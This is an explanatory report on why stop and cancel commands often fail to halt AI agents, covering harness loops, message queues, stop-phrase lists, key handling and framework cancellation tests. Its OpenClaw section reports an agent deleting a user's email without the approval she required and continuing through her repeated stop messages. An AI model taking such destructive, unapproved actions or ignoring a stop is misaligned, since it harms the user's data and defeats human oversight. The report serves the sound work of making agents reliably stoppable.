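# Stop and cancel commands that fail to halt running AI agents

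## What happens between pressing stop and the agent's last action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run shell commands, edit files, send email or browse the web, and it may take dozens of such actions on a single instruction. A person can try to halt it by pressing a stop button, hitting a key such as Escape, or typing "stop". People do this fairly often. In one person's logs from a desktop agent program, Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, counted 40 pieces of work that the person stopped and 320 that ran to completion.

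An agent sometimes keeps acting after the user presses stop. It may delete the next file in line, finish a command that the screen already lists as aborted, or return to the cancelled task when the user next types something. The cause is usually a fault or design choice in the ordinary software around the model, rather than in the model itself, and finding it means tracing the stop request through that software.

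### How an agent runs

A language model only writes text, and a program called the harness turns that text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a request containing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The reply streams back in small pieces and contains either a message for the person or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, and the person then has control again.

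A turn is everything from the person's message to that point, and it can contain hundreds of tool calls. A step is one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow from the reply.

Suppose a person asks an agent to tidy a Downloads folder by backing up the photos, deleting the old installers and emailing the invoices to the accountant. The model first requests a listing of the folder, and the harness runs the request and returns 400 file names. The model's next reply contains three tool calls. The first starts uploading the photos as a background process, which keeps running without the turn waiting for it. The second deletes sixty installers one at a time, and the third sends the email. This harness runs calls in order, so it launches the upload, starts the deletions and holds the email. When it has deleted twenty installers, the person notices a file they need on the list and presses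 Escape.

At that moment the deletion is an in-flight call, meaning the harness has started it but it has not finished. The email is a queued call, which the model has issued but the harness has not started. An effect is a change in the outside world, counted from the moment the tool can no longer withdraw it. The email would become an effect once the mail server accepts it. The effects so far are twenty missing files and however many photos have reached the backup service. The remaining forty deletions and the email may or may not follow.

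### The path of a stop request

A stop request first has to reach the agent, and it can fail at this point by arriving as ordinary input, arriving late, or never arriving. In Claude Code, a coding agent, pressing Escape interrupts the turn, but a message typed while the agent is working goes into a queue. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model receives the message once the running tool calls have finished. Under that rule, if a person sent "stop" after the twentieth deletion, the model would receive it after the sixtieth, and perhaps after the email too.

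Next, the harness's control loop has to detect the stop command. Joshi contrasts checking for a stop once per step, which adds little overhead, with checking before every tool start and every new model request. If the loop checks too rarely, the agent starts another action before the next check. In the folder example, a once-per-step check happens after the email has been sent.

If the person presses Escape while the model is still writing its reply, the harness has to close the connection and discard the partial reply, along with the results of any file reads it started early. Many harnesses begin harmless reads before the reply is complete. The stop can fail if the harness treats the interruption as a network fault and resends the request, or if it runs a half-written tool call from the partial reply.

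Queued calls should be easy to stop because they haven't run yet. If an email is queued, for example, the harness drops it and records that it did not run. The stop fails if the harness works through the rest of its queue before halting. It can also fail for calls waiting at an approval gate, where the harness pauses until a person allows or rejects an action. If the approval prompt stays on the screen after the stop, a late click on "Allow" can still run the action.

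In-flight calls are harder to stop because the work is happening outside the control loop. A shell command runs as a separate operating-system process, often with child processes, and the harness has to kill all of them. If a tool is on another machine, the harness can only send it a notice. Under the draft text of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, tool servers should stop work on a cancelled request, but they may ignore the notice if the request cannot be cancelled. The notice may also arrive after the work is done. A server that does stop should send no response, and the harness should disregard any later response, so the harness can't tell from the lack of a response whether the work has stopped. In the typical failure, the harness stops waiting for the call and lists it as aborted, but the call runs to completion, as a shell command did in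 Joshi's own harness.

The photo upload is harder to stop because the loop is not waiting for it, so ending the loop does not affect it. A helper agent, a second agent that the first one starts, is similarly hard to stop. It has its own loop, queue and tool calls, and the stop command has to pass through those too. A stop can therefore end the first agent but leave the helper running.

Even if all activity has stopped by this point, the harness still holds the stored conversation. Bolin explains that each new turn resends this history to the model, including earlier messages and tool calls. The model's only information about a cancelled task comes from that record. If the record contains a request to tidy a folder and a half-finished deletion but no mention of a stop, the job looks unfinished. The failure here is that the record omits the stop or describes it wrongly, for instance by stating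 that the person refused permission when they had only pressed Escape. Joshi recommends separate wordings for calls that did not run, calls that did not finish and calls that another agent stopped.

Then the person types a new message, such as "which files did you delete?", and the model receives the old task along with the question. The agent may answer and then resume deleting.

### What "stop" can mean

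Some of these outcomes are clearly faults, but others depend on what the person and the product's designers each took "stop" to mean. The word has at least five possible meanings, which differ in what happens to the folder. Each row of the table includes all the guarantees of the row above it and adds one.

| Meaning of "stop" | Queued email | In-flight deletion | Background upload | The task in later turns |
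|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the reply | Goes out | Runs on | Runs on | May resume |
| Start no new action | Never goes out | Runs on | Runs on | May resume |
| End running actions | Never goes out | Halts | Runs on | May resume |
| End everything the agent started | Never goes out | Halts | Halts | May resume |
| Never resume | Never goes out | Halts | Halts | Stays cancelled |

The person who pressed Escape to save a file needs at least the third meaning. It is less clear that they want the fourth, since the photo backup is harmless and they may want it to finish. A programmer who interrupts an agent mid-edit will often want the development server it started to keep running. Anthropic lists development servers among the commands that people commonly run in the background of Claude Code, and provides a separate task view for stopping background work. Escape in Claude Code also keeps any messages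 the person had queued and sends them right away. This suits someone who wants the agent to drop its current task and start the next one, but someone who had queued "then do the Desktop folder" and pressed Escape to freeze the agent would be alarmed to see it start on the Desktop.

Versions of the Agent Client Protocol, a published standard for messages between an agent and the program a person uses to control it, also differ in what a cancel command stops. The *Prompt Turn* page of version 1 states that an agent receiving a cancel notice should stop all model requests and tool calls as soon as possible. In version 2, which its developers announced as a draft, a cancel covers only queued messages and foreground work, meaning the active response and whatever it is waiting on. Background work that the agent has listed keeps running, and the person's program has to cancel each item separately,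 where the item allows it. The developers made this change because, according to their announcement, agents now run for longer and do more in the background, and a design built around one user-started turn was preventing useful behaviour.

An agent that halts the deletion, drops the email and leaves the upload running can fully comply with the version 2 draft of the Agent Client Protocol. But a person can reasonably expect "stop" to end everything, including background work, so the button is misleading when the interface doesn't show what it covers. The draft partly addresses this by requiring any agent that reports its background work to include the current list in every state update, so the interface can show that the upload is still running. Reporting is optional, though, so a missing list does not mean that nothing is running.

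### When a stop holds

"Stop" means different things in different products, so this report uses one test that works for all of them. A product passes if, after the person has learned from it that a run has stopped, that run has no further effects. The test is clause B4 of a four-part definition of what a stop should guarantee, from *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026). The other clauses cover approvals, rejections and resumed runs.

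Because the criterion compares effects with what the person has learned, it does not require every product to mean the same thing by "stop". A product that ends the reply and lists the upload as still running passes, because it has not reported the whole run as stopped. A product that prints "Stopped" while the upload continues fails. That upload is an orphan, which means work that continues, or an effect that occurs, after its run has been reported as cancelled.

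Khan judges whether a stop worked by when an action reaches its commit point, after which the tool cannot revoke the action on its own. Computation alone does not count, so if a cancelled program spends another second comparing file names and then discards the result, the folder is unchanged. If the mail server accepted the email before the stop was reported, the stop came too late but the report was true, even if the accountant's phone buzzes a minute later. If the server accepted it after the report, the stop failed, however little computing was left to do. The rule also makes testing simple, because Khan's test tools write a log entry exactly at the commit point and every trial gives a yes or a no.

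The criterion covers only whether the harness reports the agent's status accurately, not how quickly the agent stops. A harness could show "stopping" for thirty seconds while the agent deletes the remaining forty installers, then show "stopped", and still pass. The delay between the keypress and the "stopped" message therefore needs to be judged separately.

Whether a stop meets the criterion also depends on which report counts. Both versions of the Agent Client Protocol advise the person's program to mark unfinished tool calls as cancelled as soon as it sends the cancel notice, before the agent has confirmed anything. The version 2 draft describes this mark as a display hint that the agent's own final status will replace. Someone looking at the screen can't tell that the mark is provisional, and on a strict reading, a deletion between the mark and the final status breaks the criterion. The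 Model Context Protocol more safely suggests that interfaces indicate when someone has *requested* cancellation.

Khan calls this an implied contract. People expect it because of the controls' names, their documentation and practitioners' advice, but the frameworks do not formally specify it. A product that fails the test does not do what its users have reason to expect, and it is for its maintainers to decide whether that is a bug or a deliberate choice. The nearest thing to a published rule is in version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol, which says an agent must answer "cancelled" once all ongoing operations have been successfully aborted. The rule binds only agents that adopt the protocol, and the instruction to stop the operations is a "should". If an agent's tool server may ignore a cancellation and never confirms one, the agent may also be unable to determine when the conditions for answering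 "cancelled" have been met.

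## Stop requests that do not reach the control loop

A stop request can reach an agent as a control signal or a chat message. A key or button sends the control signal to the harness, which acts on it without input from the model. A chat message enters the conversation, and the agent keeps running until the model reads it and responds by stopping.

The second route is slower because a model reads the conversation only at the start of each request, so a message that arrives while the model is writing or a tool is running has to wait for the next request. Meanwhile the harness keeps running the tool calls it already has. Someone who types "stop" into a chat window usually can't tell which route the message will take. Some harnesses treat it as a signal, some pass it on as text, and some do either depending on the exact wording.

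### How a typed message waits

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its developers document the wait in unusual detail. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Steering queue* gave this order of events for a message sent while the agent is working:

1. The model asks for one or more tool calls.
2. The harness runs all of them.
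3. The harness marks the end of that step.
4. It takes the waiting messages out of the queue.
5. It adds them to the conversation and sends the model its next request.

In the Downloads example, the email would therefore go out before the model saw the word "stop".

By November the developers had shortened the wait. Under OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a harness that runs calls one at a time now checks for new messages before every call except the first. A "stop" typed during the deletions still would not interrupt them, but the harness would skip the email call and tell the model that it had not run. When the harness runs calls in parallel, it launches the whole batch and skips nothing. OpenClaw's browser panel also has a "Send now" link, which gets the message through sooner by interrupting a running tool, if the tool supports that. The run continues, and the model still decides what to do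 next.

OpenClaw calls this arrangement steering, one of four modes in its *Command queue*. Two others, "followup" and "collect", hold messages until the whole run has ended, which may be hundreds of tool calls later. In "followup", each message then gets its own turn, while in "collect", compatible messages share one. In the "interrupt" mode, any new message aborts the run and the agent starts on that message instead. A worried user would want "interrupt", but they would also lose an hour's work if they sent a routine message such as "thanks, and check the spam folder too". Even in steering mode, a message has to wait for the run to end if the agent is running on Codex and Codex is in the middle of a code review or a manual compaction, because Codex refuses new input during both.

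Chat SDK, a library for building chat bots, by default discards any message that arrives while the bot is still handling an earlier one in the same thread. It raises an error inside the program but does not queue or retry the message. An agent built on this default would lose a typed "stop" this way, though developers can choose a different setting.

OpenClaw's `/stop` command takes the control route. To stop a whole session, the harness cancels the queued turns before the active run, because otherwise a queued turn could start when the active run ends, leaving the session only half stopped. The harness then reports the outcome. A stop request in ordinary language gets no such report, and OpenClaw warns that queueing or steering the request does not confirm that the turn has stopped. Even an acknowledgment that the message was sent doesn't mean that the running agent has processed it.

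### The OpenClaw inbox case

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that OpenClaw had started deleting her email and that she could not stop it from her phone. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced her posts and described the accompanying screenshot.

Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. This time the agent began running deletion commands, which appeared in the chat as it issued them. At 6:00 PM she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. A comment in one of them read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Another comment used the term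 "nuclear option" for a command to trash everything from before February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep.

Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a later exchange in which she told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she had killed all the processes on the machine. The agent replied that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* put the number in the thousands without giving a source. The accounts in Krebs on Security (2026) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) are also based on Yue's posts, so the case rests on one person's report and screenshots.

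Two things went wrong, and Yue's explanation covers only the first, that the agent acted without approval. She attributed this to compaction, in which the harness replaces older conversation with a summary so that it fits the model's context limit. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that her original instruction was lost in the process. When she asked afterwards whether the agent remembered the instruction, the agent said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This is weak evidence against her account, because her question restated the rule, so the model had it in its context again whether or not the summary had kept it.

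Compaction does not explain the second failure, in which the agent kept going after she told it to stop, because her stop messages were new and obeying them didn't require remembering anything from earlier in the conversation. OpenClaw's code suggests a likely explanation, though this is an inference that Yue did not make herself. A code change from that week, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that the harness had until then recognised a typed stop only if the whole message was `/stop` or one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". It ignored capitalisation, but did not recognise a stop message that contained any extra words.

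None of Yue's four messages fits that list, so the harness would have handled them as ordinary chat. The default mode at the time was "collect", which holds chat until the run is over. realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026) dates the switch to steering by default to April 29, two months later. If Yue had not changed the setting, her messages were held while the deletions ran, and the model had not read them when she killed the processes. The model may also have read them and continued, which would be a different failure and need a different fix, but the chat would look much the same in both cases.

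Readers who replied to Yue pointed out that a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Sending that word alone from her phone would therefore probably have aborted the run, but her longer, more emphatic versions went into the queue.

### Which words count as a stop

OpenClaw (2026) published version 2026.2.24 on February 25, two days after Yue's post. The release expanded the list of stop phrases, which now included all three of her commands.

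| Time | Yue's message | Stop before the change? | Stop in version 2026.2.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) do not name Yue, so the connection is again an inference, but "stop don't do anything" has no other obvious source. In the first version of the change, a test required that "do not do that" should *not* trigger a stop, but the developers had reversed this by the time of the release. The release also added stop words in other languages and made the harness ignore punctuation at the end of a message. Before that, "STOP!" would not have matched the list because of the exclamation mark.

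The developers kept the rule that the phrase must be the entire message. The rule makes sense because "stop using bullet points" is an instruction about style and should not abort anything. But a fixed list will always miss some of what people type when they are alarmed, such as "Stop, you're deleting my email." The first version of the February change would have missed even "stop, don't do anything", because the code removed punctuation only from the end of the message and left the comma in the middle.

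The list also changes. By September 2026, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* listed twenty English phrases, which now included "halt" but no longer included "wait". Someone who had learned in February that "wait" stops the agent could now be sending it an ordinary message without realizing it. `/stop` has not changed, so it is the safer command to learn.

### Keys that do something else

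A key or button bypasses the message queue, but the program still has to determine which action the keypress is meant to trigger. Most agent programs use Escape for several actions, such as closing a menu, refusing a request or stopping the agent. If the wrong part of the interface handles the keypress, the control loop never receives the stop request.

In opencode, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal, pressing Escape twice stops the session. ranxianglei (May 2026) reported in *fix(tui): allow session interrupt (ESC) when dialog is open* that any open dialog disabled this and every other shortcut. The worst case was a permission dialog. When the user dismissed it, the model retried the same tool and the harness opened a new dialog, which disabled the shortcut again. The user could refuse each action but could not stop the agent from asking. The stop function also did nothing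 unless the cursor was in the text box, and an open dialog moves the cursor out of it. The contributor proposed removing both restrictions for the stop shortcut alone, and had been running that version for several days without trouble.

Claude Code's main conversation can sit idle while helper agents keep working in the background. According to Anthropic, Claude Code silently ignored both Ctrl+C and Escape in that state until version 2.1.49, released in February 2026. The release notes don't give a cause, but the keys may have acted on the main conversation, which had nothing to stop. Shortly before the fix, in version 2.1.47, Anthropic had moved the command for killing background agents from a double Escape to Ctrl+F, so users who relied on the old shortcut may have found that it did nothing. Since version 2.1.49, pressing either Ctrl+C or Escape twice within three seconds kills all the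 background agents.

An interrupt can also fail because it arrives too early. In sessions controlled by another program, Claude Code dropped interrupts that arrived at the very start of a turn, and the turn kept running. The only sign that the stop had failed was that the usual "Interrupted" notice did not appear. Anthropic fixed this fault in a later release, version 2.1.162.

One complaint about Antigravity, Google's coding environment, combines both routes. On Google's developer forum, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu, in *[Antigravity IDE / Agent Execution] Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, wrote that there was no working stop button while the agent ran a terminal command. Typing "please stop previous process" didn't help either. The program held the message and showed a notice that the executor had not yet processed the previous input. A reply advised closing and restarting the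 application to kill the running processes, or waiting for a timeout, 30 seconds by default. This is one user's report from one Linux machine, and the person who replied treated the problem as interrupts failing to get through rather than as the intended design. Unlike Yue, the user could see from the notice that the message had not gone in. Restarting the application to kill the processes is essentially what Yue did with her Mac mini.

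### Staged keys

Some programs deliberately delay a stop by requiring a second keypress or using the first for a smaller action. The main argument is that people press Escape by accident, or press it meaning something else, and an accidental stop can ruin a long piece of work. Dialogs make such mistakes more likely because they can appear without warning while someone is typing. Crush, another terminal coding agent, ignores all keys for a moment after a permission dialog opens. Klukas added this behavior in *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens (#3055)* for dialogs that open at times the user doesn't control. In Codex, Escape closes an open menu and stops the task only if no menu is open. Some terminals report the press and release of a key separately, and the Codex change *fix: esc in /agent* includes a test that releasing Escape just after the press has closed the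 menu does not also stop the task.

GitHub gives another reason for staged keys in the documentation for Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal. People often want to change one thing without ending the work in progress. They may want to refuse a single request or remove a queued instruction they no longer need.

Pressing Escape in Copilot CLI may not stop the agent, even when the user means it to. If a permission dialog is open, the keypress refuses that one request and Copilot continues working. If prompts are queued, Escape acts on those before it affects the running operation. A person who had queued three follow-up tasks and then saw Copilot deleting the wrong directory could press Escape, see something on the screen change, and reasonably believe that the deletion had stopped.

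During 2026, GitHub changed Ctrl+C so that it takes more presses to stop an operation when prompts are queued. In June, GitHub described Escape as the gradual key and Ctrl+C as the immediate one. With three prompts queued, the first Escape cleared all three but left the operation running, and a second cancelled it. A single Ctrl+C cleared the queue and cancelled the operation. By September, GitHub had made both keys gradual whenever prompts are queued. Each press of Ctrl+C now removes the most recent queued prompt, and Ctrl+C cancels the operation only once the queue is already empty. With three prompts queued, cancelling takes four presses instead of one.

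Escape also became slower. The first press while Copilot is working only brings up a reminder to press again, and the second must follow within half a second to cancel the operation. Clearing three queued prompts and then cancelling takes at least five presses. The documentation is not entirely consistent about whether queued prompts must be cleared first. It also lists what a quick double Escape does during an operation, starting with cancelling a running shell command, and that list does not mention queued prompts.

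Removing queued prompts one at a time keeps users from losing prompts they want. Under the June rules, one press of Escape cleared the whole queue, so a user who wanted to drop only the last of three prompts lost all three. But fixing Escape did not require changing Ctrl+C. The argument for staging is strongest when a second key still stops everything in one press, because users can then remove single prompts with one key and use the other to halt an agent that is deleting their files. Copilot CLI had such a key in June. By September, a user with queued prompts had to count them to know how many times to press Ctrl+C, or keep pressing it until the work stopped.

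## Tool calls that start or finish after the stop

An agent may keep acting after a stop request reaches the harness. How much more it does depends on how soon the control loop next checks for the request and whether the harness can end a tool call that is already running.

### Where the control loop checks

In a typical design, the keypress sets a "cancelled" flag in memory, and the control loop checks the flag at fixed points. The agent keeps running until the next check, which may come only once per step or before every tool call.

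The difference matters when one reply contains several calls. Suppose a model's reply contains four calls, A to D, which run in order and take 2 seconds each. The user presses stop at 3 seconds, when B is half finished.

| What the harness does | Calls that run | Last call ends | Screen shows "stopped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks once per step | A, B, C, D | 8 s | 8 s |
| Checks before every call | A, B | 4 s | 4 s |
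| Kills the running call | A, half of B | 3 s | 3 s |
| Stops waiting for the running call | A, B | 4 s | 3 s |

With one check per step, C and D start after the person has pressed stop. Checking before every call prevents this with almost no overhead and limits the overrun to the rest of the current call. If the person is equally likely to press stop at any moment in the eight seconds, the average overrun falls from 4 seconds to 1.

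If B were a ten-minute test suite, though, the person might wait most of ten minutes for the check before C, so a harness that runs long commands also needs a way to kill them. But killing a call may leave behind a half-written file or a half-finished database change. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, lets developers cancel a run immediately or after the current turn, according to a survey of stop controls in *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026).

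B ends at 4 seconds whether the harness checks before every call or merely stops waiting for B. The harness that stops waiting looks faster only because it shows "stopped" a second before B ends. Khan's test allows no effects after a reported stop, so this harness fails if B's effect occurs during that second, while the one that waits for B passes.

Checking for a stop before every call doesn't help if the harness starts the calls in parallel. If calls A to D all started at time zero and the person pressed stop at 1 second, all four would already be running and there would be no calls left to block.

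The flag may also be clear when the loop checks it but change a millisecond later, just as the call starts. Zhan and colleagues close this gap in their system by checking again at the moment an action takes effect. This second check and any incoming stop command need the same lock, so the stop comes either entirely before the action or entirely after it.

The gap is longer when an agent's parts run on several machines, because the stop command has to travel between them. In Zhan and colleagues' three-site test system, the busiest site confirmed 99% of commands within 2.3 seconds. If the stop in the example took 2.3 seconds to arrive, it would reach the loop at 5.3 seconds, and C would run to completion even if the loop checked for a stop before every call.

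### A late "Allow"

A call waiting at an approval gate has not started, so a stop should always be able to prevent it. Whether it does depends on when the harness checks the stop flag. Suppose the harness finds the flag clear and then shows a prompt asking whether the agent may send an email. Two minutes later the person presses stop, but the prompt stays on the screen. If they then click "Allow", perhaps thinking the prompt belongs to a newer task, the waiting code sends the email because it does not check the flag again.

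To prevent an approval from starting a tool call after a stop, the harness can close every open approval request when the stop arrives and check the stop flag again after each answer. Checking the flag again matters because the approval and the stop can arrive at almost the same time.

Ordinary tests can easily miss this case. Khan built a separate gate program that rejects any approval arriving after a cancellation, then weakened one of its checks to see whether tests would detect the fault. Tests that ran one operation at a time missed it because cancelling the run had already discarded the waiting request. The fault appeared only under a tool that tries the possible orderings of two threads, where an approval and a cancellation can overlap.

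### Why running code may not stop

To end a call that is already running, the harness has to interrupt the tool's code, and how it can do that depends on how the code runs.

Many agent frameworks are written in Python and run many tasks on one thread. Each task runs a coroutine, a function that can pause while it waits for something, such as a reply from a website. When a program cancels a coroutine, Python raises an error inside it at its next pause, and the error normally ends the function. A coroutine in the middle of a long calculation therefore keeps running until its next pause, and one that catches the error can continue even after that.

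Many ordinary Python functions never pause to let other code run, so running one on the main thread would freeze everything else there until it finished, possibly including the code that handles the stop button. Frameworks therefore run such functions in a separate worker thread. Python has no safe way to kill a thread from outside, so cancelling the task ends only the coroutine waiting for the thread's result, and the function keeps running until it finishes. The rest of the program receives a cancellation error immediately, just as it would if the work had stopped.

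JavaScript has no equivalent of Python's cancellation error. An asynchronous operation returns a promise, an object that represents a future result, and a promise has no cancel command. Developers can pass the code an `AbortSignal`, an object used to signal a stop request, but the code has to check for that request. JavaScript's built-in function for web requests does so if it is given the signal. A tool that performs several operations in a row without checking the signal will run all of them, even after a stop is requested.

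A separate operating-system process is easier to stop, because the operating system can kill it whether or not its code cooperates. Zhan and colleagues surveyed stop controls and found that only killing a process forced running work to end. The others mostly rely on the running code to cooperate.

The person pressing stop can't see any of this. Two tools may do the same job and look identical on screen, but one stops and the other keeps running because it was written as an ordinary function instead of a coroutine.

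### Cancellation in six frameworks

Khan's July 2026 study mainly concerns actions that run while an agent waits for approval, but it also tested cancellations and timeouts. A timeout is a stop triggered by a time limit instead of a person. As with a cancellation, the action should not take effect once the program has reported the timeout.

For each framework, Khan wrote a minimal program with no language model in it. A tool starts, the program cancels the run or lets a deadline pass, and the framework fails the test if the tool's log entry appears after the calling program has received notice of the stop. Leaving out the model makes the results repeatable, and each was the same in at least three separate environments.

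| Framework and version | Cancel, tool on a worker thread | Cancel, tool written as asynchronous code | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Effect landed | Stopped | Effect landed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Effect landed | No result | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Effect landed | Stopped | Effect landed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Effect landed | Stopped | Asynchronous tools stopped; the SDK rejects timeouts on synchronous tools |
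| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Effect landed | No result | Effect landed, and the error came only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Not applicable | Effect landed | Effect landed |

In all five Python frameworks, tools running on a worker thread still took effect after cancellation. LlamaIndex has its own command for cancelling a run, but it doesn't reach the thread. All three Python frameworks with results for coroutines stopped them. LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, gave the opposite result for the same logic. It acknowledged the cancellation, but the tool still took effect.

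Timeouts varied more. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. In both cases, the tool call took effect after the program had reported the timeout.

CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late work had finished. It passes the strict test because nothing happened after the report, but the deadline did not prevent the action or release the waiting program on time. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejected any attempt to set its built-in timeout on a synchronous tool (an ordinary function that cannot pause), so a developer discovers the limitation while writing the program. Khan takes these differences as evidence that the failures are avoidable.

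The "Stopped" results may not apply to tool calls that act outside the program. In these tests the effect was a log entry inside the same program, and the framework interrupted the coroutine before it wrote the entry. If a coroutine has already sent a payment request and is waiting for the reply, cancelling it ends only the wait, and the bank may still process the payment.

Khan considers these failures less severe than those involving approvals, because a cancellation can miss only one effect already in progress. That is true of the test programs, but a real tool call can contain many effects. In the Downloads example, the deletion call still had forty installers left to delete when the person pressed Escape.

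### Stopping a task in Temporal

A developer might try to avoid these problems by running the agent on an engine designed for long-running work. Khan tested Temporal, a widely used one, with server version 1.31.2 and Python library version 1.30.0. Automatic retries were off, so repeated attempts could not affect the results.

In Temporal, an activity is a unit of outside work. A running activity can send heartbeats, short messages confirming that it is still working, and Temporal uses these exchanges to notify it of a cancellation. Khan cancelled the same blocking activity with and without heartbeats. With heartbeats, the activity received the cancellation and did nothing further, but without them it completed its effect after the calling program had received the cancellation.

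Heartbeats thus let a tool check for a stop request while it runs, much as the control loop checks between tools. They made it possible to halt blocking work on a worker thread, which none of the five Python agent frameworks could do. But developers have to add heartbeats to each long-running tool, and a tool without them looks normal until someone tries to stop it.

Timeouts had the same weakness. An activity that overran its deadline still finished its action after the calling program had received the timeout, and Temporal's log recorded the late completion. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours, so Khan does not count either as a broken guarantee.

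### Later releases

Khan's results apply to particular releases, and maintainers may have changed the behaviour since. The survey by Zhan and colleagues covers later versions of LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. It also covers several other frameworks and two protocols, A2A and the Model Context Protocol, which define how agents communicate with each other and with tools.

| Framework or protocol | What an operator can cancel | Work already under way |
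|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.16 | One run or several | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | A streamed run, now or after the turn | Asynchronous tools stop at their next pause; synchronous tools continue |
| CrewAI 1.15.28 | No stop command, only time and iteration limits | Guardrails and human review come after execution |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | A run or the whole runtime | Asynchronous tools and code executors stop; synchronous tools finish |
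| Semantic Kernel 1.45.0 | A group of agents (experimental) or the whole runtime | Agents that have already received messages continue |
| A2A 1.0.x | One task at a time | The agent attempts to cancel, with no guarantee of success |
| Model Context Protocol, July 28, 2026 revision | A request or a task | The receiver may ignore the cancellation |

Nothing in the survey suggests that the later versions fixed the problem. According to the survey, asynchronous tools in the OpenAI Agents SDK stop and synchronous ones continue, which is also what Khan measured seven minor versions earlier. CrewAI still has no stop command, so Khan's cancellation test on the earlier version presumably used Python's own cancellation.

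This is weaker evidence than repeating the tests would be. Zhan and colleagues based the table on official documentation and released software, so it could miss a fix that the maintainers did not document. The table also leaves out LlamaIndex, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework, although it includes AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, which Microsoft Agent Framework replaced.

### Commands that finish after "timed out"

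Khan's test programs isolate the failure, and Joshi found the same problem in Crewroom, a working desktop harness. Joshi gave a command a 3-second limit in the mode that carries out one instruction and exits. Crewroom reported that the command had timed out, but the command ran until it finished, and the turn stayed open for 45 seconds. An abandoned worker thread produces an early, false report and CrewAI's timeout produces a late one, whereas Crewroom gave a false report and still waited.

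A false report is worse than no report because it gives the person a reason not to check. If the command had been uploading files, they would probably assume the remaining files had stayed on their computer.

Joshi proposes that when a command exceeds its limit, the harness should either kill it and tell the model, or move it to the background and track it until it ends. Moving it to the background lets a long build or download that is close to finishing complete, but it also leaves a running process that a later stop has to find.

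Crewroom's basic check for a stop worked. In Joshi's tests, the harness started no new tool call or model request after a stop, though it still failed the wider checklist item on stopping.

Joshi wrote Crewroom and assessed it without a second rater. Crewroom passed 11 of the 30 checklist items, failed 14 and was not tested on 5. Developers have little reason to invent faults in their own software, so the failures are credible, but the passes deserve more caution. The timeout case shows that the fault exists in Crewroom, but not how common it is in other harnesses.

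### Tools on other machines

A harness can only request that a tool on someone else's server stop. Zhan and colleagues quote the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol as saying that the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A stricter rule would help only with servers that could stop but don't, because a server cannot interrupt some actions, such as the delivery of an email it has already handed over.

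After a stop, the harness may be unable to determine whether a tool call took effect. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) separates what happened in the outside world from what the harness has observed, which may be success, failure or an unknown outcome. If a person presses stop while an agent is paying an invoice and the payment service never replies, the outcome is unknown to the harness, whether or not the payment went through.

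Each obvious next move can then go wrong:

- If the agent tries the payment again, it may pay the invoice twice.
- If it assumes that the payment went through, the invoice may remain unpaid.
- If it requests a refund, it may get one for a payment that never happened.

Waiting avoids these mistakes but leaves the outcome unknown. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no harness can reliably resolve such a case without help from the tool, for example a way to look up the outcome, or the ability to recognise a repeated request and return the original result without paying again. They derive this limit from their definitions and leave a formal proof for future work.

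The Model Context Protocol's experimental tasks feature provides part of this help. The server returns an identifier that the harness can use to check whether the work has finished. After a stop, the harness could show "cancellation requested" and update the message when it receives the outcome. Trofimov and Novikov point out that cancelling a task still depends on the server's cooperation and does not undo what the task has already done. The identifier can also get lost before it reaches the harness, which leaves the outcome unknown.

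A harness also can't tell in advance which tools will cause this problem. Servers can use four standard hints to label whether a tool only reads data, is destructive, is safe to call repeatedly, or interacts with the outside world. None of them covers cancellation or how to look up an outcome. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry and found that 26 percent had none of these hints.

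After a stop, the harness could use the read-only hint to warn the person only about calls that might have changed something. It could discard the result of a file search that finishes late, for example, because the search changes nothing. However, the protocol does not enforce the hints, so the harness would depend on each server to describe its own tools accurately.

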